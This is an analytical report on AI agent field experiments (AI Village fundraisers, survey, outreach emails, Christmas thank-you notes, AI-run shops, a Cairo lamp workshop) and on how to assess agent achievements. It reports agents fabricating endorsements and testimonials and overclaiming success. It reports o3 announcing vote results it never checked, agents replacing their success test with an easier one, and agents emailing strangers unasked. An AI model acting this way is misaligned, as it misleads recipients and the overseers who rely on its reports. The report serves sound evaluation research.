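Tekofsky thinks the total was lower mainly because fewer people were excited to follow along. The chat was closed, so viewers could no longer join in, and many now use AI agents at work, which makes a fundraiser run by agents less of a novelty. This fits what is known about the 2025 donors. If they gave because they enjoyed taking part, closing the chat removed their reason to give.

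Staff had also stopped letting agents contact strangers freely, after complaints about unsolicited email the previous December. *$205 Raised for Doctors Without Borders* (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) quotes Binksmith's instruction, "No unsolicited outreach to humans," which also covered posts on some websites. On 14 April staff introduced the tool for requesting approval, but a fault in it lost all of that day's requests. Sonnet 3.7 had been able to send its press release without asking anyone. The 2026 agents might have raised more with the same freedom, though the agents of late 2025 had used it badly.

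Even where they could post, the agents misjudged their readers. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) immediately said that it was an AI, which Luna had not done in its job advertisement. But it justified the choice of charity by citing unnamed "EA-aligned analysis", although readers there tend to ask to see the analysis. The 2025 agents had at least quoted an estimate of $3,500 per life saved. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted progress reports on the same site, and readers gave them negative scores.

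The agents also had the wrong target. They believed the 2025 campaign had raised $232. They had raised about $300 and were celebrating beating that total when Binksmith told them the real figure was $1,984. They then made more things and raised another $210. An operator who wants agents to beat a record should put the record in their instructions, since agents can't be relied on to look it up correctly.

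People kept helping the agents after the chat was closed. A supporter called Minuteandone told GPT-5.4 that it could open a YouTube channel, which it had assumed was impossible, and pointed out broken links under the videos. Minuteandone also objected that the site's thank-you generator "feels kinda like your lying", because the notes weren't personal and the agents hadn't written them. The agents fixed these faults quickly. But one supporter was doing much of their testing, so Tekofsky's description of the campaign as showing "fully autonomous capabilities" is a little too strong.

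The campaign made no sense as a way of funding medical care. Binksmith puts the Village's computing and infrastructure costs in mid-2026 at about $10,000 a month, nearly 20 times what the 17 donors gave. AI Digest ran the campaign to see what the agents would do. Tekofsky does not conclude that newer models are worse fundraisers. The models, rules, charity and public interest had all changed at once. To compare the models, AI Digest would have to run both generations in the same month under the same rules, with a separate donation link for each.

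### A survey without an experiment

On 8 September 2025, staff gave the Village's agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents decided to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations.

The first design varied three features of the AI, two with three options each and one with two, for a total of 18 conditions. With five scenarios per condition, the agents needed 90 versions of the material. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, or seven per condition. These details come from AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a machine-written summary.

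Tekofsky, in *Research Robots*, considers the design good but far beyond what the agents could carry out. Sonnet 3.7 added rooms, human experimenters and time slots that did not exist. The plan also promised participants money, confidentiality and ethics approval, but the agents had no budget or ethics board, and the Village publishes almost everything its agents do.

Staff sent three messages to stop the agents from misleading participants. They suggested a design that needed none of these things. Four days in, a staff member named Zak told the agents to stop planning and choose something they could do with a computer and an internet connection. On 16 September he noticed that their materials still promised confidentiality. The agents removed the promise and added a warning that anyone could read the answers. It is unclear whether anyone had responded before the change.

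Meanwhile, GPT-5 had written its own survey, which promised payment and mentioned an ethics review board. The survey misled nobody only because GPT-5 never shared it. Published studies usually mention payment, privacy and ethics review, so an agent that imitates their paperwork may copy the promises without checking whether it can keep them. An operator could prevent this by supplying a consent statement that the agent can't edit.

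### Thirty-nine responses

The agents had more trouble finding participants than writing questions. Reddit blocked them, and Discord, a chat service, showed them puzzles designed to keep out bots. LinkedIn's login kept failing, and Hacker News, a technology forum, required email confirmation, but the email never arrived. The agents also asked for human helpers, and one helper posted the survey to only one of the eight Discord servers on the agents' list.

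Opus wrote to more than 25 professors at universities such as MIT and Stanford, mentioning their research, but almost none responded. Sonnet 3.7 recruited most of the participants, first through a large email campaign in which it had made up most of the addresses, and then through a tweet. Tekofsky reports that the most effective methods were Twitter, email and human helpers, all of which staff had reminded the agents about.

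The agents collected 39 responses, 31% of what they needed. The respondents were mostly men aged 25 to 34 with college degrees. That is roughly what one would expect if many already followed the Village or its subject, but nobody recorded how each respondent found the survey.

On the last day Opus exported the data and discovered that the agents had never assigned anyone to a condition. They had meant to assign participants by the last digit of their birth year. The survey asked for that digit and for participants' feelings about it, but the agents hadn't written the step that would show different people different material, so everyone took the same questionnaire.

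In any case, a digit has only ten possible values, so the agents could not have used it to assign people to 18 conditions without combining it with something else. With 39 participants, each condition would have had about two people. In its later review of 2025, AI Digest describes the problem as a missing control condition, which understates it, because the study had only one group and so had no groups to compare.

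A test run should have caught this. Before the launch, Opus, Sonnet and Gemini filled in the survey. Opus then calculated statistics from the three responses and concluded that the sample was biased because all the participants were young and preferred not to state their gender. It did not notice that all three had seen the same questions. An operator could instead require the agent to show two finished surveys from different conditions and point out how they differ.

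The survey is still the closest the Village came to success in asking strangers for something. Thirty-nine people spent a few minutes answering it without pay, and the agents wrote the questions and invitations themselves. Staff paid $59 for a month of the survey service because the free version allowed only ten responses.

### Three hundred emails to charities and journalists

The next month the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty. Opus 4.1 built a web tool for checking which benefits a person might qualify for, and the Claude agents began emailing charities about it. In November the agents built a daily puzzle modelled on the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

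Over two weeks, four Claude models tried to send about 300 of these emails. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Heifer International, which works on hunger and poverty, was the only charity to answer. It sent separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both explicit rejections. AI Digest's timeline reports no responses, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and Tekofsky's account is based on the two replies. Only a few dozen of the 300 attempted messages arrived, so the agents' real response rate was several times higher than one in 300, and a person sending unsolicited emails might not have done much better.

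Sonnet 4.5 misread Heifer's rejection. In its reasoning, it wrote that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to show that the charity had reviewed the tool. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it, and called this social proof. The other agents repeated the claim to charities and increasingly exaggerated it. Their emails about the puzzle contained similar made-up claims, though no misleading report from Sonnet 4.5 had prompted them.

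| Agent | What it told recipients | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | "Heifer International validated and deploying globally" | Heifer had rejected the tool in an email to Opus itself |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded | Another Village agent, o3, had tested it |
| Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and one or two more charities were joining | No charity had adopted it |
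| Sonnet 3.7 | Teachers had praised the puzzle, with quotations | Sonnet had made up the testimonials |
| Haiku 4.5 | "Major healthcare organizations nationwide" had deployed the puzzle | It had made up the organisations |
| Sonnet 4.5 | It had followed a games channel "for years" | It had joined the Village on 30 September |

Opus is the most puzzling case. It had understood its own rejection correctly, and its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof each time it wrote the opposite. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. Unlike the forgotten bread order in Stockholm, this error can't be explained by the limits of the context window.

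In the puzzle campaign, most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first but became less accurate after five to ten emails. They probably modeled each email on the earlier ones, and slightly stronger claims made a better pitch. To test whether the earlier emails were the cause, an operator could have the agent write every email from a fresh context with the same short list of facts, and check whether the emails stayed accurate.

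Gemini 2.5 Pro sent only seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky suggests it may be the Village's most reliable model. Seven emails are too few to show that Gemini is reliable, because several of the Claude models were also still accurate after seven. GPT-5 did worse over the same number, with false endorsements in some of its seven emails.

No recipient is known to have acted on a false claim. Part of the risk fell on Heifer, which had turned the agents down twice before they used it as their main reference. A small charity that trusted Heifer's judgement might have sent poor families to a benefits tool that nobody at Heifer had endorsed. The agents' other failure, inventing addresses, limited the damage. A later model that made the same kind of false claims but found the right addresses would have misled far more people.

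### Thank-you notes at Christmas

The Village's agents found many more real addresses in December. On 22 December 2025, staff asked them to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week, counting only those the recipient confirmed they appreciated.

The agents mostly sent thank-you emails, and they replaced the staff's test with an easier one they called "Law M", which checked that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the number of emails in the Sent folder had gone up. By Christmas Day they had counted 157 acts. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) mentions one confirmed warm reply from outside, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-repair business. GPT-5.2 wrote "no reply needed" in the subject line of its note to the Carpentries, a charity that teaches programming, which was considerate but made the note unlikely to pass the staff's test.

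Claude Opus 4.5 sent thank-you emails to well-known programmers. It had discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals the author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, recovered the log of the email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Opus reported finding Pike's address at 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day. Its sessions kept ending before it could finish the email, so it entered the recipient, subject and body separately, and at 18:43 it confirmed that the email had been sent. It had already thanked the programmers Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum that morning, and after emailing Pike it immediately began looking for a fourth recipient.

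Pike posted the email on Bluesky with an obscene attack on the people behind it. "I can't remember the last time I was this angry," he wrote. Van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop." Dan Abramov, another well-known developer, asked Opus to tell the whole Village that spamming people is not kindness, and to confirm when it had.

Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, received an email from Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, posted under the username richhickey, he called it "sycophantic blather" and answered with his own thanks to the AI industry for taking people's work, raising electricity bills and eliminating entry-level jobs. He also predicted that such emails would flood every remaining channel between people, who would always have to filter them out.

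None of these recipients had mistaken the sender for a person. Opus signed with its model name, and a notice at the bottom of Pike's email said that it came from an AI system. Disclosure did not prevent offence, partly because people objected to an AI offering gratitude at all. Willison also saw people blaming Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment, because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5". An operator can avoid this by putting its own name first.

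### Who should decide to write to a stranger

Willison's main complaint was that the agents could contact real people without human review, an objection he later repeated about the Stockholm café. He thought AI Digest's November article on the 300 emails "completely misses the point". At that time, the article treated the invented addresses as a lucky protection and said that the agents had "sent" the emails, which it has since changed to "attempted".

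Binksmith replied on Twitter that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, and that they need email accounts for AI Digest to learn how well they do real tasks such as organising events. He thought the time the agents had wasted was "pretty minimal", but conceded that AI Digest should probably have changed the prompt during the poverty goal. Hawking, in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, also quotes him as saying that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

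Binksmith is probably right about the time. If 150 people each lost a minute, the total was two and a half hours. But the same defence applies to any single batch of spam, and Hickey was worried about thousands of operators each deciding that their own batch is harmless. It also doesn't address Pike's complaint, which wasn't about lost time. Binksmith acknowledged that people reacted more negatively than AI Digest expected, which is a good reason to ask a few likely recipients beforehand.

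On 26 December, staff told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents stopped and began preparing contributions to open-source software. Thirty-seven minutes after the first rule, Binksmith told them not to submit code or comments on GitHub either. The second rule was necessary because volunteers who maintain software have to read unwanted contributions, just as Pike had to read an unwanted email.

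The agents followed both rules at once and wrote a field guide to "consent-centric" kindness. At a community member's suggestion, they then built a web form where people could ask for help, with consent boxes and a limit on the number of requests. The form was working within hours. They asked Binksmith to approve it and spent the afternoon checking for his answer, but he did not reply that day.

Their quick change of plan suggests that the agents could reason well about consent once someone had raised it. The original goal had called for both volume and confirmed appreciation. If the agents had kept checking for appreciation, they would have seen on the first day that the emails weren't working. Staff could have made that test harder to replace by counting the replies themselves and posting the total each morning.

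Willison first thought that changing the prompt was too weak a fix and that AI Digest should have disabled the agents' email. He then realised that each agent has a whole computer and could open a free account elsewhere, so AI Digest had to rely at least partly on instructions. The approval tool of April 2026 has the same weakness, since it works only if the agent uses it. But it meets Willison's main demand, because a human now decides whether a stranger receives a message.

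### Whether the false claims were lies

When Tekofsky wrote about the 300 emails in November 2025, she declined to call their claims lies. AI Digest had run 16 models by then and had not noticed a "smoking gun", meaning an agent that states in its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) that it intends to lie, and then lies. When Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers, its chain of thought contained only a note that growth figures would "demonstrate relevance".

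The emails led AI Digest's staff to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intention to fabricate something and then did it. These agents reported web addresses that didn't exist or actions they had never taken. Tekofsky published the result in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* in February 2026.

The two statements are compatible, because the first was about what staff had noticed and the second came from a search. The search found 64 cases in 109,000 summaries, or about one in 1,700, so it is not surprising that people reading selected passages had missed them. Some of the 64 may also date from after the November article, because the review covers the Village up to December.

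The 64 cases are best taken as proof that agents sometimes state an intent to deceive, and as a minimum count. A summary can leave out an intention that was in the full reasoning, and an agent can deceive someone without writing down that it means to. The cases make up about 0.06% of the summaries, but this is not a rate of lying, because most of the summaries probably concern moments when the agent had nothing to gain from a false statement, such as clicking a button.

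Whether the emails were lies depends on the definition of lying. James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told Communications of the ACM that lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it, and that AI systems can't lie because they have no intentions. On this view, even the 64 cases weren't lies. But an operator needs to distinguish an agent that plans a fabrication in writing from one that mixes up two charities, and this definition leaves no word for that difference.

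Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, by contrast, argues that a model which makes up an answer generally knows it is guessing, since researchers have seen features associated with deception activate when models do this. The article doesn't call this lying, because the model has no better answer to give. That explains an invented email address quite well, but it doesn't excuse Opus, which had a better answer about Heifer in its own notes.

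People close to the Village haven't always been as cautious as Tekofsky. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog, who wrote about the Village as "we", listed "lying" among its agents' behaviours and linked to the article that had avoided the word.

Alternatively, the agents may have included testimonials, user numbers and a famous partner because successful pitches normally contain them, with little regard for whether they were true. This would explain why nearly all the reported errors helped the sender, whereas ordinary confusion should sometimes have made the tool sound less popular than it was. However, Tekofsky chose her examples partly because they were funny, which favours the grand ones. Someone with access to the transcripts could settle the point by counting how many false statements in a random sample made the agents look good.

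o3, the Village's most persistent source of false statements, seems to have had a different problem. When it lacked a piece of information, it often invented a plausible placeholder, then treated the placeholder as real after condensing its memory. When asked to build a personal website, it invented a person called Alex Doe. AI Digest compared models and found this habit far more often in o3 than in the others.

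Forgetting doesn't explain everything o3 did. During the 2025 event planning, viewers asked for a public vote on whether it should remain leader, and o3 announced results in its favour without checking the votes. Sonnet 3.7 checked and found that 9 of 13 opposed o3. AI Digest eventually removed o3 from the Village after it had repeatedly given false information for months.

An agent's intent to deceive affects which safeguard will work for the operator, even though it makes no difference to the person who receives the email. Software that scans an agent's reasoning for stated intent could have flagged the 64 cases, but it would have missed the Heifer emails because the reasoning behind them stated no intent to deceive. Catching those emails required someone to compare each claim with its source before sending, in this case two short rejections in the agents' own inboxes.

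## How to judge what the agent itself achieved

Someone had to compare the agents' emails with the replies in their inboxes to discover that the endorsements from Heifer were false. Reports of these experiments need similar checking. A café opened in Stockholm and 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, but readers can't tell from either fact how much the agent contributed.

Four questions help to judge what the agent itself achieved. How many people did the agent ask, and how many did what it asked? Which human help did the result depend on? Why did people agree? When something went wrong, was the cause the model, the scaffold or the arrangement with the people?

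*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a published standard. It covers long, messy tasks in real settings, which people assess by reading the agent's logs closely. Almost every published experiment it surveyed lacked a clear statement of what was measured, a record of human interventions, public logs, or an account of cost alongside capability. One of the paper's authors works at AI Digest, so the criticism comes partly from people who run such experiments.

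### Counting requests and completed steps

A reader needs to know how many people the agent asked, how many agreed and how many physical steps people completed. Most reports leave out at least one of these. Anthropic published neither the number of restocking requests in its first shop nor the number of refusals. Luna offered jobs to about half of the people it interviewed, but nobody has said how many offers it made. For the park clean-up, there is a count of people who signed up but not of people who came.

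A success is hard to interpret without knowing how many people the agent asked. If Luna wrote to three painters and one took the job, its message was probably good, but if it wrote to sixty, persistence alone could explain the hire.

Someone other than the agent should count the results. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of test runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. Those agents could have opened the files they skipped, but an agent reporting on a shelf it can't see has no direct way to check it, so receipts, photographs and a count at the door are better evidence than its summary.

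### Finding the help that mattered

Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. They tried this with an agent that built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Other agents that have to wait for people could run up similar costs.

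An assessor should ask what would have happened without each human intervention, as well as whether it was avoidable. Whether an intervention was avoidable shows who was at fault, but not whether the agent could have reached the goal alone. Apple's rule that a human must approve the release was not the agent's fault, for example, but the app would not have been released without that approval. Andon's signature on a lease is the same kind of help.

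A simple tally of human interventions would count AI Digest's payment for the survey service the same as a reminder to stay on topic. But without the payment, the agents would have had ten responses instead of 39, unless they had found another free service.

Counting human input can also lead an agent to hide that it needs help. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they would judge it on avoidable human input. The agent then made up a phone number for Apple's form, and they think their instructions may have encouraged this. An assessor should look for places where an agent guessed when asking would have been better. For example, a shop manager under the same rule might invent a delivery time to avoid asking for one.

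The log should include help from people who don't work for the operator, such as a clerk who ignores a bad instruction or a viewer who fixes a link. Their corrections make the agent look more competent but rarely appear in the operator's records.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a vending business that a model called Beam runs in the cafeteria of its developer's New York office. Andon now uses the number and type of human interventions as a measure of the agent's independence. It no longer acts as the supplier, as it did for Claudius, so Beam has to arrange its own stock and deliveries. The evaluation is still running, and the report gives no results.

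### Asking why people agreed

The simplest way to judge a person's motive for helping is to ask what they would have done if a human had sent the same message. A barista would probably have opened the café for any manager who paid the same wage. Schiavo might not have given up her evening for a human writer, since she wanted to set a precedent of kindness towards an AI. These experiments provide very little evidence that an agent's message persuaded anyone who was neither paid nor drawn by the novelty of a request from an AI.

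Publicity gave some people another reason to agree. Stern got an article out of the vending machine, and a start-up paid to have its name on one of Mona's pastries. These were sensible decisions, but AI-run cafés won't be able to offer the same publicity once they are common.

Publicity may motivate the operator too. Barmann writes in SFist that Andon Market has "no clear purpose for existing beyond as a marketing tool" for Andon, and admits that his own coverage helps the company. He also thinks the dismissal could foreshadow what happens at ordinary businesses. Andon says that working relationships like the one between Luna and its staff may become very common. It says it wants to study dismissal, one of the most sensitive parts of the relationship, so that this future is a happy one for humans. Petersson adds that developers are increasingly training models to pursue goals ruthlessly.

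Both accounts can be true. Andon offers a platform that lets other businesses hand their operations over to agents, so a famous shop is useful to it regardless of what it learns there. The charge matters to an assessor because Andon has a reason to keep paying the rent of a shop that loses money as long as reporters keep coming, so the shop's survival is poor evidence that Luna runs it well. The company could answer the charge by publishing its routine records, starting with the full financial accounts.

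### Two lamps in Cairo

In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) count the setbacks as well as the successes of their experiment, which allows an unusually complete assessment. They had the model GPT-6.1 Sol direct two workers in Cairo by chat for five shifts in October 2026. The model had 7,000 Egyptian pounds to build as many USB desk lamps as it could from parts, and it built two.

The agent contacted suppliers through about 60 calls and emails and four web forms, but got no usable quote. All the information it could use came from the workers' calls and visits. Even in person, 12 of the workers' 19 first requests for an item failed because the shop had none, not enough or only the wrong type.

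The workers had a clear motive to cooperate, since the operators paid them from a separate budget. They knew before the first shift that an AI would direct them, could refuse anything unsafe, and could stop the whole project with a command that the agent couldn't see. Their cooperation therefore shows that two paid people will follow an AI's instructions under good conditions, but it shows little about whether an agent could have recruited them.

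The failures had several causes:

| Cause | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Model | It bought one of a shop's five folding stands, turned down card that could have made more, and sent parts to a technician 75 minutes away |
| Scaffold | The email tool hid the text of four suppliers' replies; the phone budget covered ten calls, eight of which never connected |
| Human arrangement | The workers made roughly 23 mistakes in 19 hours each, such as misreading an instruction |
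| Scaffold and workers together | Money stayed reserved until a worker reported a payment or cancellation, and the workers often left requests open |
| Outside world | Shops ran out of parts and rides took longer than the app predicted |

The problem with reserved money shows that a failure sometimes can't be attributed to a single cause. On the last afternoon, the agent saw only about 100 pounds available, although the workers had reported spending just 3,045 pounds. Either a better spending tool or more careful workers would have prevented this.

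The stands are a simpler case. Each cost 180 pounds, so the four that the agent didn't buy would have used about a tenth of its budget. The agent later had several finished lamp heads and nothing to mount them on. Ahmed and Khalil conclude that the agent's own decisions held it back more than the shops or the workers did, and the missing stands support that conclusion.

To see how much human guidance could change the result, Ahmed and Khalil built a simulation of the first two shifts. A second copy of GPT-6.1 Sol plays the workers, the shops and the city, using facts from the real attempt. They ran it with and without a one-page note of the kind a previous manager might leave, which explains where to buy parts and who can wire them. They used five versions of the simulated city, and the table gives the average number of lamps per trial:

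| Agent | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-6.1 Sol delivered 9.2 lamps with the note and about one without it. The note therefore accounts for about eight of the nine lamps, though an intervention log would list it as a single item. If Ahmed and Khalil had published only the 9.2, a reader would conclude that the model can run a small workshop through other people. A fairer conclusion is that it can carry out a plan after somebody else has found the shops and the electrician.

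The exact size of the effect is less certain. Ahmed and Khalil revised the note twice while testing it on GPT-6.1 Sol, and it includes advice about that model's mistakes, which may be why it helped Opus less. The simulated wiring technicians were also always on time, while the real ones missed three of five promised times. Ahmed and Khalil say they have no evidence that simulation scores predict how an agent would do with real workers.

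### The cases compared

The table below applies the same questions to the main experiments. The last column lists the human help, or in two cases the restriction, that most affected the outcome.

| Case | Target | Result | Why people took part | Decisive intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Profit | Net worth fell from about $1,000 to $770 | Part of their job | Andon's staff obtained and shelved the stock |
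| Project Vend, second phase | Profit | Steady weekly profits from October 2025 | Part of their job | The operators added cost records and advance payment |
| Newsroom machine | Profit | Loss of more than $1,000 | Curiosity and a story | A reporter had agreed to stock it before it arrived |
| Andon Market | Profit | Balance down from $100,000 to $60,000 by September 2026 | Wages | Andon signed the lease and employed the staff |
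| Dismissal at Andon Market | A reliably staffed shop | One employee dismissed after 17 late shifts | Not applicable | Andon asked Luna to reconsider the employee |
| Stockholm café | A café that pays its way | No profit by November 2026 | Wages | Andon supplied the company and almost certainly more money |
| Story event | 100 guests | 23 guests | Curiosity; knowing the host | Staff told the agents to use a public park |
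| Park clean-up | A clean park | Ten sign-ups in the Bronx; no published turnout | Interest in the project | None known from staff; a volunteer organised a group |
| June 2026 showcase | An in-person event | 15 guests from more than 70 sign-ups | Interest in the Village | AI Digest assigned an event organiser |
| Charity drive, 2025 | $7,000 | $1,984 | Fondness for the agents | Viewers could talk to the agents, and gave most of the money |
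| Charity drive, 2026 | More than in 2025 | $510 | Interest in the Village | Staff banned unsolicited outreach |
| Survey | 126 participants | 39 participants | Goodwill; interest in AI | Staff demanded a simpler plan and paid for the survey service |
| Acts of kindness | Appreciation confirmed by recipients | 157 acts by the agents' count; one warm outside reply known | Nobody had asked them | Staff stopped the emails |
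| Cairo lamps | As many lamps as possible | Two lamps | Wages | The operators hired and paid the workers |

The story event, the first charity drive and the survey reached 23%, 28% and 31% of their targets. These percentages aren't comparable because the targets were set in different ways. The story event's target of 100 guests came from an idea on Twitter, while the survey's target of 126 participants came from a calculation for a study that the agents never ran.

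In most of the cases listed, the people would not have been there, or would have had nowhere to go, without the operator. The clean-up is the most likely exception, but it also has the weakest record of what happened.

### Do people follow an AI manager's instructions?

None of the shops or events had a human manager doing the same job for comparison. Several controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 address closely related questions.

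Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, measured obedience most directly. Participants changed the extensions of computer files while supervised by either a human or Pepper, a humanoid robot. The supervisor urged participants on when they seemed reluctant, for instance when they paused for more than ten seconds. Obedience was 75% under the human and 63% under the robot. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants changed an average of 355 files under the human and 224 under the robot.

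Participants averaged 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 under the robot, which is hard to reconcile with those totals. At those speeds, the robot's group would have worked for about five hours and the human's for little more than two. A few very slow participants may have raised the average. A robot in the room is also quite different from a manager who exists only in a chat window, and the study can't show which of them people would find easier to ignore.

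In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 people made pickaxes in the video game Minecraft for real money. The researchers randomly assigned them to a human manager, a human advised by an AI, or one of two AI managers. The AI managers rated the work and set the pay, but they were not language models and could not talk to the workers.

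| Manager | Average pay per round | Effect compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | |
| Human advised by an AI | 26 cents | No clear difference in fairness or motivation |
| AI using fixed rules | 18 cents | No clear difference in fairness or motivation |
| AI trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 11 cents | Workers felt less fairly treated and less motivated |

The study measured morale, not obedience, but it is a reason to be cautious about the friendly comments from Luna's and Mona's employees. People may object less to a poor deal when software offers it. Dong and colleagues suggest that workers are less likely to read disrespect into a machine's decision.

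The most relevant experiment may be one by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati, who registered their plan in advance and found that an AI manager improved the performance of human teams through communication alone. It is hard to assess, because *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) mentions their working paper without giving the experiment's size or numbers. In Agachan and colleagues' own experiment, the workers were also AIs, and managers who could send work back made the reports slightly less useful. The AI writers responded to criticism by adding words like "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues suspect that this happens only when both sides are language models, so tests on AI teams are a poor substitute for tests on people.

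In an earlier workplace trial, the requests were closer to ordinary instructions. The BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?* describes the trial, which compared human and AI managers and involved 27 people at a marketing agency. The AI got employees to plan their day in advance 44% of the time, a human manager 45%, and the two together 72%. The rates for logging in on time hardly differed, at 42%, 44% and 46%. The trial was tiny, and the company that makes the AI manager ran it with academics.

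*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that field studies show no measurable difference in performance under AI managers, but that workers dislike having one. In *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview-based study, workers said that AI-assigned tasks were presumed correct, and they lacked ways to challenge patterns in who got the worst jobs. Some experiments whose titles sound relevant address a different question. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025), for example, tests how people react when a human or AI manager gives a teammate a £0.50 award.

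No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to do physical work under either a language-model agent or a human manager and counted the instructions they carried out. An operator with a shop could do this fairly cheaply by having a human and an agent manage alternate weeks with the same staff, budget and tools.

### Whether newer models did better

Newer agents clearly did better than older ones on work they could do by themselves. Tekofsky reports that GPT-5.2 has not invented a phone or a budget, as o3 habitually did. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in the Village's chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Sonnet 3.7 played eight matches and made eight exhibits. The comparison between the two Claude models is fairly good because they had the same goals in the same weeks, with nearly the same tools.

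Later results were often worse on goals that depended on people. The second charity drive raised about a quarter as much as the first, and the 2026 showcase drew fewer guests than the story event. But conditions had also changed, partly because the newer models could do more. Once agents could work without constant help, Binksmith and his colleagues closed the chat, which removed the audience that had given most of the money. When agents began to find real people's addresses, staff restricted the agents' emails.

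The newer agents also caused some of their own difficulties. Kozobarich found that in the second charity drive they put more effort into proving that their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors. The outreach ban explains part of this, but the agents treated trust as the main obstacle even where they were free to post.

At the office shops, Claudius got a better model and tools while its customers were losing interest in tricking it, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate.

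The lamp simulation kept the task constant, and its results suggest that which model does better may depend on the help available. Opus did better than GPT-6.1 Sol without the note and much worse with it. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the two models ran in different scaffolds.

### What a single run can show

Tekofsky describes the Village's results as "existence proofs", concrete examples of what agents can do, and warns that another run might have turned out quite differently. The description suits the failures better than the successes. A single invented endorsement is enough to show that agents sometimes invent endorsements. The event with 23 guests also depended on viewers, staff and a willing host, so it shows only what the agents could do with that help.

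It also matters whether a result came before or after the chat with viewers closed. Tekofsky lists $200 of merchandise sales among the agents' achievements after the closure, but also reports that staff closed the chat midway through that goal, so some of the sales may have come while viewers were still helping. The 98 subscribers that Opus 4.5 gained for its blog in a week are a clearer example of independent work, though Village viewers often served as the agents' audience.

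Each model in the Village has had one continuous memory, so its habits may come from its history. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded many supposed software errors in its notes and then treated its next wrong click as another one. A fresh copy might never have developed that habit. AI Digest has given a few Village goals to single agents, which typically did about as well as the whole group.

Ahmed and Khalil's repeated trials give some idea of how much luck can matter. When Opus didn't have the note, 88% of the variation in its lamp counts came from differences between its three attempts in the same simulated city. Andon has run its one Stockholm café only once, and a second attempt with the same model and budget might have avoided the problem with the eggs or gone bankrupt in May.

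Most of the numbers also come from the operators. Anthropic, Andon and AI Digest have all published embarrassing failures, so they deserve more trust than ordinary advertisers. But funny failures also attract attention, so operators may report them more readily than routine corrections by staff. A reporter in the shop can count the candles, but needs Andon's records to learn how often someone corrected Luna.

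The AI Village is the easiest of these experiments to check, because AI Digest has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers. Staff messages appear in the agents' chat, so an outsider could count how often staff intervened in each goal. Researchers could also measure which agents most often over-report their success, as Binksmith suggests. No independent study of the data seems to have appeared yet.

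*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows why one would help. It uses AI Digest's published account to analyze the invented list of 93 contacts, and argues that the belief spread from agent to agent through shared files, without any message. But AI Digest reports that o3 told Sonnet to look up the list, and Tekofsky blames the agents' readiness to agree with each other. If the belief spread mainly through files, an operator should label which ones somebody has verified; if it spread mainly through messages, the agents need a rule about checking what a colleague tells them. The transcripts should show whether the file or the message came first.
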